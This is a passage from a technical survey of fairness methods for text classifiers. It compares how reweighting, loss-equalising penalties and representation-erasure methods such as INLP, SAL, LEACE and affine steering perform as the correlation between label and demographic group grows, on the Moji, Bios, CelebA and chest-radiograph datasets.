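Both sums run over all cells, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. With two groups, the within-class penalty works like changing weights, adding λ to the weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracting λ from that of the other. At a ratio of 0.8, happy AAE tweets have a weight of 0.4 in the loss and happy SAE tweets 0.1. A λ of 0.15 would change both weights to 0.25, as reweighting does. A λ of 0.5 would change them to −0.1 and 0.6, so training would raise the loss on happy AAE tweets until the two groups' losses met. FairBatch can't do this because it adjusts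 each group's share of a batch, which can't be negative.

The global penalty also equalises losses between classes. If 90% of tweets are happy, sad tweets tend to have higher losses in both dialects, so the penalty raises the weight of both sad cells.

All three methods equalise losses as a substitute for equalising TPRs. Shen and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that the average loss in a cell approximates −log TPR. The approximation can be poor. If a classifier gives every tweet in one cell a probability of 0.55 for the correct class, the average loss is 0.60 and the TPR is 1. If it gives half the tweets in another cell a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.32, the average loss is again 0.60 but the TPR is 0.5. Researchers therefore still need to measure the TPR gap itself.

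### Results on Moji

Two studies tested these methods at a ratio of 0.8 but used different selection rules. Han and colleagues chose the model with the lowest DTO. Shen and colleagues chose settings that reduced bias while keeping accuracy close to the best achievable.

| Method | Accuracy, Han et al. | TPR gap, Han et al. | Accuracy, Shen et al. | TPR gap, Shen et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 72.5 | 39.2 | 72.1 | 40.2 |
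| Downsampling | 75.9 | 13.1 | 76.2 | 15.0 |
| Reweighting | 76.0 | 13.8 | 76.2 | 14.7 |
| FairBatch | 75.0 | 9.5 | 75.8 | 15.4 |
| Within-class penalty | 75.1 | 9.3 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Global penalty | 75.6 | 10.2 | 75.2 | 11.5 |

With downsampling or reweighting, the classifier performs almost exactly like an untreated one trained on balanced data, with an accuracy of about 0.76 and a gap of 0.13 to 0.14. This is the result expected from the cancellation, and the most it can achieve. The penalties reduce the gap further but lower accuracy by about a point. FairBatch reduces the gap more than reweighting only under the first selection rule, so its advantage depends on tuning.

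The four sweeps by Han and colleagues show how far these results extend to other training distributions.

| What varies in training | Accuracy and DTO | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio from 0.2 to 0.8, equal classes | Stable for all five methods | Stable for all five |
| Happy tweets from 20% to 80%, ratio of 0.5 | Stable only for reweighting and the global penalty | About 0.82 to 0.90 for every model |
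| Ratio from 0.1 to 0.9, 90% happy | Best for reweighting and the global penalty | Stable for downsampling, reweighting and the global penalty |
| Happy tweets from 10% to 90%, ratio of 0.9 | Best for reweighting and the global penalty; the others vary | Fairly stable for all five |

When only the ratio changes, the choice among the five methods hardly matters. It matters more when the classes are imbalanced, because downsampling (in the version that Han and colleagues tested), FairBatch and the within-class penalty all leave the class sizes unchanged. If 90% of the training tweets are happy, a classifier can treat both dialects identically and still start from prior odds of nine to one in favour of happy. In the illustration with normally distributed scores, such a classifier has no TPR gap, but it identifies 99% of happy tweets and only 19% of sad ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test set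 is 0.59, which weights that also equalise the classes would restore to 0.76.

Han and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the third sweep. In their detailed account, fairness varies with the ratio for FairBatch and the within-class penalty, but their summary lists both as consistent. The detailed account is more plausible because both methods would have to rely on the average loss of very few sad AAE tweets. With 90% happy tweets and a ratio of 0.9, these tweets make up only 1% of the training set, or about ten in each batch of 1,024.

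### Why one reweighted method degrades

Subramanian and colleagues found a reweighted method that became much less fair as the ratio rose. It builds on a loss for rare classes called LDAM, which makes the network win by a margin. If *s_j* is the network's score for class *j*, the loss for an example of class *y* is

−log [e^(*s_y* − Δ_*y*) / (e^(*s_y* − Δ_*y*) + Σ_(*j*≠*y*) e^(*s_j*))], with Δ_*y* = *K* / *n_y*^(1/4)

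The margin Δ is larger for a class with fewer examples (*n_y*), and *K* is a tunable constant. With 90,000 happy and 10,000 sad tweets, the margin for sad tweets is 1.7 times as large. With classes of equal size, the margins are equal and the loss does not account for dialect.

Subramanian and colleagues therefore added three corrections for group: weights for each cell, an adversary, and a regulariser that penalises differences between the groups' average outputs. The weighted version multiplies the loss by

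ω(y, z) = (1 − β) / (1 − β^*N*(y, z)), with β = 0.9999

where *N*(y, z) is the number of examples in the cell. The regularised version adds

ρ Σ_*z* ‖average output for group *z* − average output overall‖²

The table gives fairness as one minus the average gap, on a balanced test set.

| Ratio | Fairness, untreated | Fairness, weighted margin | Fairness, regularised margin | F-score, weighted | F-score, regularised |
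|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The weighted version is only slightly fairer than the untreated model at any ratio, whereas ordinary reweighting at 0.8 reaches 0.85 or 0.86 in the other two studies. The selection rule is unlikely to explain this difference. Subramanian and colleagues tuned the weighted version for fairness, which should have helped it, and ordinary reweighting does equally well under the different rules used by Han and colleagues and Shen and colleagues.

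The weights are a more likely cause. The formula for ω approximates inverse frequency for small cells but levels off once a cell has more than about 10,000 examples. If the training set had 100,000 tweets, the usual size for Moji, the rare cells at 0.8 would get only 1.55 times the weight of the common ones, instead of the four times that inverse frequency would give. The odds that an AAE tweet is happy would fall from 4:1 to 2.6:1, and the TPR gap in the illustration would fall from 0.57 to 0.41. The measured gap fell from 0.39 to 0.33.

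One of their other results seems to count against this explanation. When 90% or 95% of tweets were positive and the ratio was equally high, a simpler method that reweights the ordinary loss was less fair than the weighted margin loss. However, they describe the simpler method's weights as a combination of inverse class and group proportions. If that means a class weight multiplied by a group weight, the method cannot weaken the association between class and group, because the product leaves their odds ratio unchanged. Rerunning the margin loss with weights exactly proportional to 1/*N*(y, z) would settle the question.

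The regularised version is stable for a different reason. Subramanian and colleagues present the regulariser as a way to achieve equalised odds, but it ignores the true label and so encourages demographic parity on the training data. At a ratio of 0.8, 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy. In the illustration, a classifier that labelled equal shares of both dialects happy would correctly identify 59% of happy AAE tweets and 88% of happy SAE tweets, a gap of 0.28 in the opposite direction. As ρ increases, the original gap shrinks and then reverses, so some value in between removes it. The selection rule is used to find that value on the development set. The flat line from 0.92 to 0.93 therefore shows that a good setting exists at each ratio, but it doesn't show that the same setting works at all of them.

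Weighting by class alone is not a substitute for weighting by cell. With the ratio fixed at 0.8 and 90% of tweets positive, LDAM with class weights had the highest F-score in the comparison, 0.79, but its fairness was 0.62, lower than the untreated model's 0.70. LDAM with cell weights had a fairness of 0.84.

### Results on Bios

With 28 occupations, balancing genders within each occupation gives very different weights from balancing every combination of occupation and gender. Conditional weights, which do the former, depend only on each gender's share of an occupation, so a female rapper's biography counts 5.2 times as much as an average biography. Under joint weights, which do the latter, it counts 52 times as much, and a male professor's counts 0.11 times as much.

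Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared the resulting classifiers on a test set with the natural mix of occupations.

| Weights | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Equal totals for women and men overall | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Conditional balance | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Joint balance | 74.7 | 7.4 |

Equalising the overall numbers of women and men has almost no effect, since it barely changes how gender is distributed over occupations. Joint balance gives the smallest gap but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, partly because it discards the information that professors are common and rappers rare. Discarding class frequencies helped on Moji, whose test set is balanced. The ranking of the two kinds of weights therefore depends on both the test set and the method.

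In the sweep with conditional balance, Han and colleagues found similar accuracy for every method except downsampling, which they say lost too much training data. How much is lost depends on the implementation. Cutting the larger gender in each occupation to the size of the smaller would keep 75% of the original biographies. The method they describe also preserves the original proportions of the occupations. That would keep only 14%, or about 4,300 from a training set of 30,000, because there are so few male dietitians that every other occupation must shrink to match.

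The within-class penalty gave fairer results than the global one in this sweep. Han and colleagues explain that the global penalty also addresses class imbalance. It pushes easy and difficult occupations towards the same loss, which is separate from closing the gap between women and men. Under joint balance, where both kinds of imbalance change together, the global penalty did better than the other methods.

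Han and colleagues attribute FairBatch's failure at α = 1.75 and 2 under joint balance to batches with no examples from a very small cell. Their published counts suggest that the method fails when an occupation in the training set has lost one gender entirely. At 1.25 and 1.5, every occupation still in the training set has both women and men. At 1.75, the training set has male nurses but no female nurses, and female attorneys but no male attorneys, so FairBatch has no second loss to compare for either occupation. Before using FairBatch, an experimenter should check that each class in the training set contains every group.

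### When balanced data are not the fairest data

Han and colleagues' classifier, trained on Moji without debiasing, was fairer at a ratio of 0.4, where African American English (AAE) is weakly associated with sadness, than at 0.5, where each combination of dialect and label is equally common. Since the weak association made the classifier fairer, it must have labelled AAE tweets happy too often even when trained on balanced data.

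Differences in wording between the dialects could cause this. Suppose that, in the illustration, AAE tweets scored 0.4 higher than SAE tweets in both classes and the classifier could not tell the dialects apart. The TPR gap would be about 0.13 on balanced data, similar to the gaps on Moji. An opposite skew in the training data could offset this gap. Reweighting can't remove the gap at 0.5, where all its weights are one, but a method that responds to the losses can.

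Fixed weights can even increase the gap. In *FairBatch*, Roh and colleagues trained logistic regression on two tabular datasets and measured the gap between either gender's TPR and the overall TPR for the favourable class. On COMPAS, the gap was 0.239 without treatment, 0.137 with fixed reweighting and 0.022 with FairBatch. On Adult, the corresponding gaps were 0.054, 0.134 and 0.011. The measure doesn't show which gender had the higher TPR, but fixed reweighting probably overcorrected on Adult, because it is designed to remove the association between gender and income rather than the difference in TPR.

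Correlation tuning, the record-editing method of Xiao and colleagues, has the same limit. One version brings phi to zero by changing the recorded group of randomly chosen people in the advantaged group who have the favourable label. In a table with cells of 40, 10, 10 and 40 people, it would have to change the recorded group of 30 of the 40 people in the advantaged cell. A second version searches for the amount of change that gives the best sum of accuracy and fairness scores, so phi may not end at zero.

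Xiao and colleagues tested both versions with six types of model on ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute. On average, the version that sets phi to zero reduced the TPR gap by 41%, and the version that searches reduced it by 51%. For age in a credit-default dataset, setting phi to zero raised logistic regression's TPR gap from 0.06 to 0.07, while searching reduced it to 0.03. Xiao and colleagues split each dataset at random and did not vary its original correlation, so the averages don't show how either version would respond to a stronger association.

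#### Matching the correlation in use

In their later work on correlation shifts, Roh and colleagues argue that training data should have the correlation expected in use, whether or not that is zero. One reason is a limit on how fair a classifier can be under two criteria at once. If its demographic-parity gap and its TPR gaps are all at most ε, then

|P(happy | AAE) − P(happy | SAE)| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε

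On data with a ratio of 0.8, the first factor is 0.6. A classifier that is right 76% of the time in every cell has a TPR of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.24. The second factor is therefore 0.52, and ε must be at least 0.16. At a ratio of 0.5, there is no such limit on ε.

One experiment compared two methods, resampling the training data to match the expected correlation and fully reweighting it. Each was followed by the same fair-training algorithm and tested on data with half the training correlation. Runs that used FairBatch as the algorithm were measured on demographic parity.

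| Preparation of the training data | Synthetic data | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Full reweighting | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| Matching the test correlation | 0.003 | 0.027 |

Full reweighting made results worse in both cases, and also with two other algorithms. Roh and colleagues also varied the test correlation while keeping the training data fixed, the reverse of the usual sweep. When the test correlation was a tenth of the training correlation, FairBatch on its own had a demographic-parity gap of 0.108, and matching reduced it to 0.003.

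Matching requires estimating the future correlation, but a small sample can be enough. An estimate from 1,000 records of a newer income survey put the difference between the groups' shares of high earners at 0.140, when the true value was 0.147.

These results are consistent with the success of reweighting on Moji. When a test set has equal numbers of examples for each combination of label and group, the correlation between label and group is zero, so matching that correlation is equivalent to full reweighting.

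## How methods that remove group information respond

Methods that remove group information change the representation, the list of numbers a network produces from a text, whereas rebalancing and loss-equalising methods change how much each cell counts in training. They try to make the demographic group impossible to predict from the representation, so that a classifier trained on it has no group information to use. This becomes harder as class and group become more correlated, because knowing the class then helps predict the group.

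### How the main methods work

Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which tries to predict the group from the representation. The discriminator learns to predict the group better, while the encoder that produces the representation learns to help the classifier and hinder the discriminator. The encoder minimises

*L* = CE(*y*) − λ CE(*z*)

where CE is the usual cross-entropy loss for the class *y* or the group *z*, and λ sets the strength of the method. Subramanian and colleagues implement this with gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the discriminator's training signal before it reaches the encoder. Diverse adversarial training penalises its several discriminators for relying on the same features. Neither version guarantees anything about a new classifier trained afterwards, and Elazar and Goldberg's attacker could still predict race after adversarial training.

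Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts from a finished network. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group and takes the direction **w** (a vector of length one) that this classifier uses. It then removes that direction from every representation:

**x** ← **x** − (**w** · **x**) **w**

The classifier can no longer predict the group, but a new one often can by using another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the same group. With two groups, each round removes one dimension. Finally, Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the network's last layer on the remaining dimensions.

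Spectral attribute removal (SAL), the method of Shao and colleagues, calculates the covariance between each coordinate of the representation and the group label, uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that vary most with the group, and deletes the top *k*. It needs no classifiers. On the tweets it took 0.37 seconds, compared with 100 minutes for INLP, which helps when an experimenter must repeat the procedure at every ratio and seed.

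LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest average squared change that achieves linear guarding. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

r(**x**) = **x** − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (**x** − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations. Read from right to left, the formula centres the representation, rescales it so that all directions have equal variance, picks out the direction in which the group means differ (P), undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. For two groups, LEACE removes a single direction.

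LEACE uses the fact that a representation is linearly guarded if and only if its mean is the same in both groups. Any linear classifier's scores on that representation then also have the same average in both groups. These averages match exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser.

### Why correlation makes removal costly

If most AAE tweets in the training set are happy, the average AAE tweet differs from the average SAE tweet in sentiment as well as dialect. A method that equalises the two averages has to remove some of both. He and colleagues make this exact by splitting the covariance between representation and group. With *z* equal to 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE,

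Cov(**x**, *z*) = P(happy) **c**_happy + P(sad) **c**_sad + P(happy) P(sad) [P(AAE | happy) − P(AAE | sad)] (μ_happy − μ_sad)

The vectors **c**_happy and **c**_sad are the covariances within each class, and μ_happy and μ_sad are the class means. The last term points along the task direction, from the average sad tweet to the average happy one. When the classes are the same size and the groups are too, this term equals 0.25(2*p* − 1) times the difference between the class means. The multiplier is 0 at a ratio *p* of 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.8.

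The within-class part shrinks at the same time. If the dialects differ by the same vector in both classes, this part is *p*(1 − *p*) times that vector, so the multiplier falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

The earlier illustration, in which the sentiment score averages 0.7 for happy tweets and −0.7 for sad ones, shows how this affects a classifier. Suppose the representation also contains a dialect score that averages 0.7 for AAE and −0.7 for SAE, and both scores have unit variance. At 0.5, the two dialects differ on average only in the dialect score, so removing the direction between their means leaves the sentiment score intact. At 0.8, AAE tweets also have a higher average sentiment score, by 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. After removal, the classifier can use only the sentiment score minus 0.6 times the dialect score, which lowers the scores of AAE tweets on average.

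| Ratio | Multiplier, within-class part | Multiplier, task part | TPR, happy AAE | TPR, happy SAE | Accuracy, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Removal therefore reverses the TPR gap, so the classifier misses more happy AAE tweets than happy SAE tweets. Removal reduces accuracy more when the representation encodes the group only weakly. If the dialect scores were half as far apart, the direction between the group means would consist mostly of sentiment, and accuracy at 0.8 would fall to 0.67.

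### INLP in three studies

Three papers report INLP on Moji at ratios from 0.5 to 0.8, with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets.

| Study | Measure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Shao and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | F-score | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
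| Ravfogel and colleagues | TPR gap | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Shao and colleagues | TPR gap | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | TPR gap | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In all three studies, INLP lowers accuracy or F-score by at most one point at 0.5 and by at least ten points at 0.8, compared with the untreated classifier. The studies differ in where the loss begins and how large it becomes. In one, the loss grows gradually from 0.6 onward. In another, it jumps between 0.6 and 0.7, and in the third there is almost no loss until a sharp drop in performance at 0.8. The differences between the studies help separate the effect of the correlation from that of the set-up.

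#### The test set

Ravfogel and colleagues probably tested on data with the same skew as the training data, which would raise their accuracies. Subtracting (*p* − 0.5) times the gap, as for the untreated classifier, gives estimated accuracies on a balanced test set of about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.63 at the three skewed ratios. These are within four points of Subramanian and colleagues' F-scores but far from Shao and colleagues' results at ratios of 0.7 and 0.8.

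Subramanian and colleagues say they took their INLP results from the original paper, but their figures do not match its table. A fourth set of results, in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), may explain this. It gives INLP accuracies of 0.75, 0.73, 0.69 and 0.65 on the same task, with gaps of 0.12, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16. The gaps are identical to Subramanian and colleagues' at every ratio, so the two sets probably come from the same code and data. The F-scores are a few points lower than the accuracies, which happens when a classifier predicts one class too often.

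#### The number of group labels

Shao and colleagues also trained the sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets while giving the erasure methods only 5,000 tweets with dialect labels. INLP's accuracy was between 0.57 and 0.59 at every ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, class and group are not associated, so the shortage of dialect labels must be enough by itself to cause INLP's low accuracy.

Overfitting is the likely cause. With few examples and many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually find a direction that happens to separate the groups, so INLP keeps deleting directions that have little to do with dialect. Shao and colleagues mention two training set sizes. If their main experiment used the smaller one, 10,000 tweets, a shortage of data could also have contributed to the collapse at 0.8.

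#### The number of iterations

Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of the number of iterations somewhat arbitrary. Their appendix tracks accuracy and the TPR gap by iteration at a ratio of 0.8. Over the first 180 iterations, accuracy hardly changed while the gap narrowed greatly, and then both fell faster. In their main result at 0.8, the treated classifier is 17 points less accurate than the untreated one, so they probably ran more than 180 iterations.

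Han and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. At 0.8, on a balanced test set, their INLP model had an accuracy of 73.2% and a gap of 0.18, compared with 72.5% and 0.39 without debiasing. Their hidden layers have only 300 units, so removing one direction for each of their 300 linear classifiers would leave nothing to classify. They must have removed fewer directions from the reported model, perhaps because they chose it by its DTO on the development set.

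Across these studies, INLP's accuracy on balanced data ranges from 0.52 to 0.73 at a single ratio. One INLP result at 0.8 is therefore weak evidence about the method unless the study reports how many directions it removed. Plotting accuracy and the gap after every round, at every ratio, would show whether a stronger correlation lowers the whole curve or only makes the drop happen in an earlier round.

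#### Training the group classifier within one class

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that a group can remain predictable within one class even after information about it is removed from the dataset as a whole. In their classification experiments, they therefore train the group classifier in each round on examples from a single, randomly chosen class. According to the covariance formula, this should help at high ratios, because the class is constant in such a sample and the task term disappears.

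The results do not show a clear benefit from this refinement. Ravfogel and colleagues used it and lost a lot of accuracy, while Han and colleagues, who describe INLP as ignoring the class, lost none. The number of directions removed probably mattered more. Ravfogel and colleagues may also have lost accuracy because they applied INLP to a hidden layer already trained on the skewed tweets. If that layer has learned to treat AAE wording as a sign of happiness, dialect and sentiment share directions in it even within one class.

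### SAL removes less and keeps more

SAL with two directions kept the untreated classifier's accuracy at every ratio in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

| Ratio | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, SAL | TPR gap, untreated | TPR gap, SAL with *k* = 1 | TPR gap, SAL with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
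| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

At 0.8, SAL cut the gap by more than half without losing accuracy, whereas INLP closed the gap by producing a nearly random classifier. SAL was also much less sensitive to a shortage of labels. With 5,000 dialect labels, its accuracy at 0.8 was 0.71 and its gap was 0.17.

Removing the first direction has almost no effect, which is odd. For two groups and centred data, the covariance has only one direction, so *k* = 1 should remove all of it. The pattern would make sense if the program did not centre the representations. The first direction would then mostly capture the average of all tweets, and the difference between dialects would appear in the second.

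SAL's gap rises from 0.11 to 0.18 between ratios of 0.7 and 0.8. Some of the original bias may have survived, or SAL may have overcorrected, as in the illustration. These explanations call for opposite remedies, but an absolute gap doesn't show which dialect has the higher TPR. Separate TPRs for each dialect would show which explanation is right.

### Adversarial training

Han and colleagues found that adversarial training gave stable results when they varied the ratio from 0.2 to 0.8 with classes of equal size. At 0.8, the ordinary version had an accuracy of 75.1% and the diverse version had 75.7%, both with a TPR gap of 0.10. Only the results of INLP and the untreated classifier varied much.

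Subramanian and colleagues got less encouraging results. The gap for diverse adversarial training grew from 0.17 at a ratio of 0.5 to 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, while its F-score fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Their selection rule favours a small gap, so it probably doesn't explain why their model was less fair at 0.8. Different tuning is a more plausible explanation, since Han and colleagues searched widely for good settings.

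Tuning also explains how adversarial training can be stable. A discriminator trained on the whole dataset does not use the class labels, and neither does the regulariser that Subramanian and colleagues add to their margin loss. At 0.8, a large enough λ would therefore reverse the gap. Some smaller λ removes it, but that value may differ between ratios.

Class imbalance is also a problem. When Han and colleagues ran their sweep with 90% happy tweets, the fairness of the adversarial methods changed with the ratio. They suggest that the discriminator learns poorly when one group is much smaller than the other, as happens at both ends of that sweep.

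Han and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training and INLP have worse DTOs on Moji than other methods because they ignore the class. At 0.8, however, only INLP has a worse DTO, and diverse adversarial training has the best DTO of all the methods in their table.

### Biographies and a regression task

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to three kinds of text representation on Bios, using the dataset's natural distribution. With BERT, a pretrained language model, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the combined gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47, so much of the stereotype remained. When each biography was represented by its word counts, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%, and the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124.

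Shao and colleagues compared INLP with SAL on the same task. With BERT, SAL was more accurate (0.78 versus 0.69), but INLP had a smaller gap (0.06 versus 0.09). This is a trade-off, unlike the result on Moji at 0.8.

In Han and colleagues' sweep with conditional balance, INLP was the only debiasing method whose fairness varied noticeably with α. The two adversarial methods did best. Han and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator predicting gender in the same way however many occupations there are, while loss-equalising methods must compare women and men in each of 28 classes. The weaker association between gender and occupation may also have helped, because less of the task signal lies along the gender direction. Cramér's V is about 0.35 in the original biographies, compared with 0.60 on Moji at a ratio of 0.8.

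INLP did best in Han and colleagues' regression experiment. The task was to predict the valence of 2,883 Facebook posts (how positive each post is, on a scale from 1 to 9), with the author's gender as the protected attribute. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and true valence, and fairness by how similar this correlation was for women and men. For methods that need classes, they used quantiles of valence.

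| Method | Correlation (× 100) | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 63.4 | 85.2 |
| Reweighting | 63.7 | 84.7 |
| Adversarial training | 69.4 | 85.8 |
| INLP | 70.5 | 88.5 |

Han and colleagues suggest that a linear method suits such a small dataset, while the deeper methods overfit. The rise in the correlation fits this explanation, because removing directions leaves the model fewer ways to fit noise, whether or not those directions concern gender. The fairness result is less certain, because INLP's results were mixed when models predicted arousal, or emotional intensity, from the same posts. INLP had the largest difference in correlation between women and men of any method, at 0.09 compared with 0.06 without debiasing, but the smallest difference in average error. Han and colleagues did not vary the association between gender and valence, so the experiment shows how INLP handles a small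 dataset, not how it responds to changes in that association.

### Guarding the population or guarding each class

Any method that achieves linear guarding over the whole dataset must overcorrect as in the illustration. He and colleagues distinguish this global guarding from guarding within each class, where the two groups have the same average representation among happy tweets and among sad ones. They prove that when class and group are associated, no representation can satisfy both conditions and still contain a linear signal for the task.

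The proof is short. Take any linear score that is guarded within each class. It has one average for happy tweets, *g*_happy, and one for sad tweets, *g*_sad, whatever the dialect. The average for all AAE tweets is then

*g*_sad + P(happy | AAE) (*g*_happy − *g*_sad)

and the average for SAE tweets has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

β (*g*_happy − *g*_sad), where β = P(happy | AAE) − P(happy | SAE)

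Global guarding requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, *g*_happy must equal *g*_sad, and the score no longer separates the classes on average. On Moji, β is 2*p* − 1, so a globally guarded score can separate the classes on average only at a ratio of 0.5.

A globally guarded score that still separates happy from sad tweets must therefore differ between dialects within a class. If the separation is *d* in both dialects, AAE tweets must score β*d* lower than SAE tweets of the same class. At 0.8, this gap is 60% of *d*.

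He et al. liken global guarding to demographic parity and guarding within each class to equalized odds. Running LEACE or SAL on Moji and then measuring the TPR gap therefore pairs a method designed for demographic parity with a score designed for equalized odds. This mismatch does no harm at a ratio of 0.5, but it grows as the ratio increases.

#### A class-conditional eraser

He and colleagues propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), that removes only the within-class covariances **c**_happy and **c**_sad and leaves the task term alone. It uses the LEACE formula, with P covering both directions after rescaling. Fitting it requires class and group labels for the same examples, but the resulting eraser is one fixed map that works on new texts without either label. In the illustration, TC-LEACE would delete the dialect score and keep the sentiment score, giving an accuracy of 0.76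 and no gap at any ratio.

They tested it on images, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For leakage, they report a conditional AUROC, which compares only images of the same class and so excludes what the class label already reveals about the group.

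#### Face images

In CelebA, each of the 40 labelled attributes can serve as a class or as a group. He et al. chose 100 class-group pairs before the main experiment, and 85 had enough images for every combination of class and group. They ran each pair with four pretrained image networks. Unlike a correlation sweep, comparing pairs changes the task as well as the association, so it is closer to comparing occupations in Bios.

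The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684. It averaged 0.226 in the third of pairs with the strongest association, which corresponds to a ratio of only 0.61 on Moji. In that third, LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039 through comparisons between images from different groups. The theory predicts the loss there because the forced shift between groups changes only those comparisons. A formula derived from the theorem, using only measurements made before erasure, predicted this loss well across all pairs (R² of 0.92 to 0.96). An experimenter could use it to estimate the loss at each ratio before running an eraser.

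In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the test He and colleagues had specified in advance (p-values of 0.056 to 0.109 after correction for multiple tests), so the benefit is well supported only for strong associations.

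LEACE and TC-LEACE both left most of the nonlinear leakage in place. After LEACE, a linear attacker that saw only the new images' representations had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55. Stronger attackers, which included small neural networks and knew the class, had a conditional AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, and 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage remained. The conditional AUROC after TC-LEACE was less than 0.01 lower than after LEACE.

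#### Chest radiographs

The second test used 19,237 radiographs from a New Zealand hospital and had a much stronger association. The class was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the protected attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77, equivalent to a ratio of almost 0.89 on Moji.

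| Measure | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax AUROC, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax AUROC, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Conditional AUROC for the tube, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Conditional AUROC for the tube, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, and TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss with nearly the same conditional leakage. LEACE also produced the predicted reversal. Before erasure, a pneumothorax was easier to detect in patients with a tube than in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. After LEACE, it was harder to detect in patients with a tube. TC-LEACE avoided this reversal. It also performed better than LEACE when He and colleagues compared only images without tubes, so its advantage did not come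 only from preserving a shortcut.

TC-LEACE is limited when few examples combine a given class and group. Only 170 images showed a tube but no pneumothorax, which left about 100 for fitting the eraser in each run. In the class without pneumothorax, the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 against 0.608). A sweep on text would have the same problem at high ratios. With 28 occupations, TC-LEACE would need to estimate up to 28 directions, and the one for rappers would depend on only 88 women.

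### Affine steering

Instead of deleting a direction, affine steering moves the representations of one group to match those of the other. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, prove that the smallest change that equalises the two averages is to add the difference between the group means to every representation in one group. A second version, MiMiC, also matches the covariances. For a source group *a* and a target group *b*, it applies

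**x** ← W(**x** − μ_*a*) + μ_*b*, with W = Σ_*a*^(−1/2) (Σ_*a*^(1/2) Σ_*b* Σ_*a*^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_*a*^(−1/2)

The matrix W changes the spread of group *a* to match that of group *b*. Singh and colleagues report reducing gender bias in biographies and dialect bias in tweet sentiment.

Both versions equalise the group means over the whole dataset, so the theorem from He and colleagues applies to them at any ratio other than 0.5. Because the average AAE tweet is happier than the average SAE tweet at a ratio of 0.8, shifting AAE tweets by the full difference between the means moves them towards sadness as well as towards SAE wording.

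He and colleagues tested post-hoc orthogonalization, which makes the same kind of shift, on the radiographs. It raised a neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no erasure. The shift had moved images with and without tubes to different positions along the diagnosis direction, which made them easier to tell apart within a class. Calculating the difference between dialects separately for happy and sad tweets would avoid this problem during fitting, but applying that correction would require the class of each new tweet. Affine steering already requires each new tweet's dialect. A direct correction of the log-odds requires the same information, so it is a suitable baseline for affine steering.

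### Nonlinear erasers

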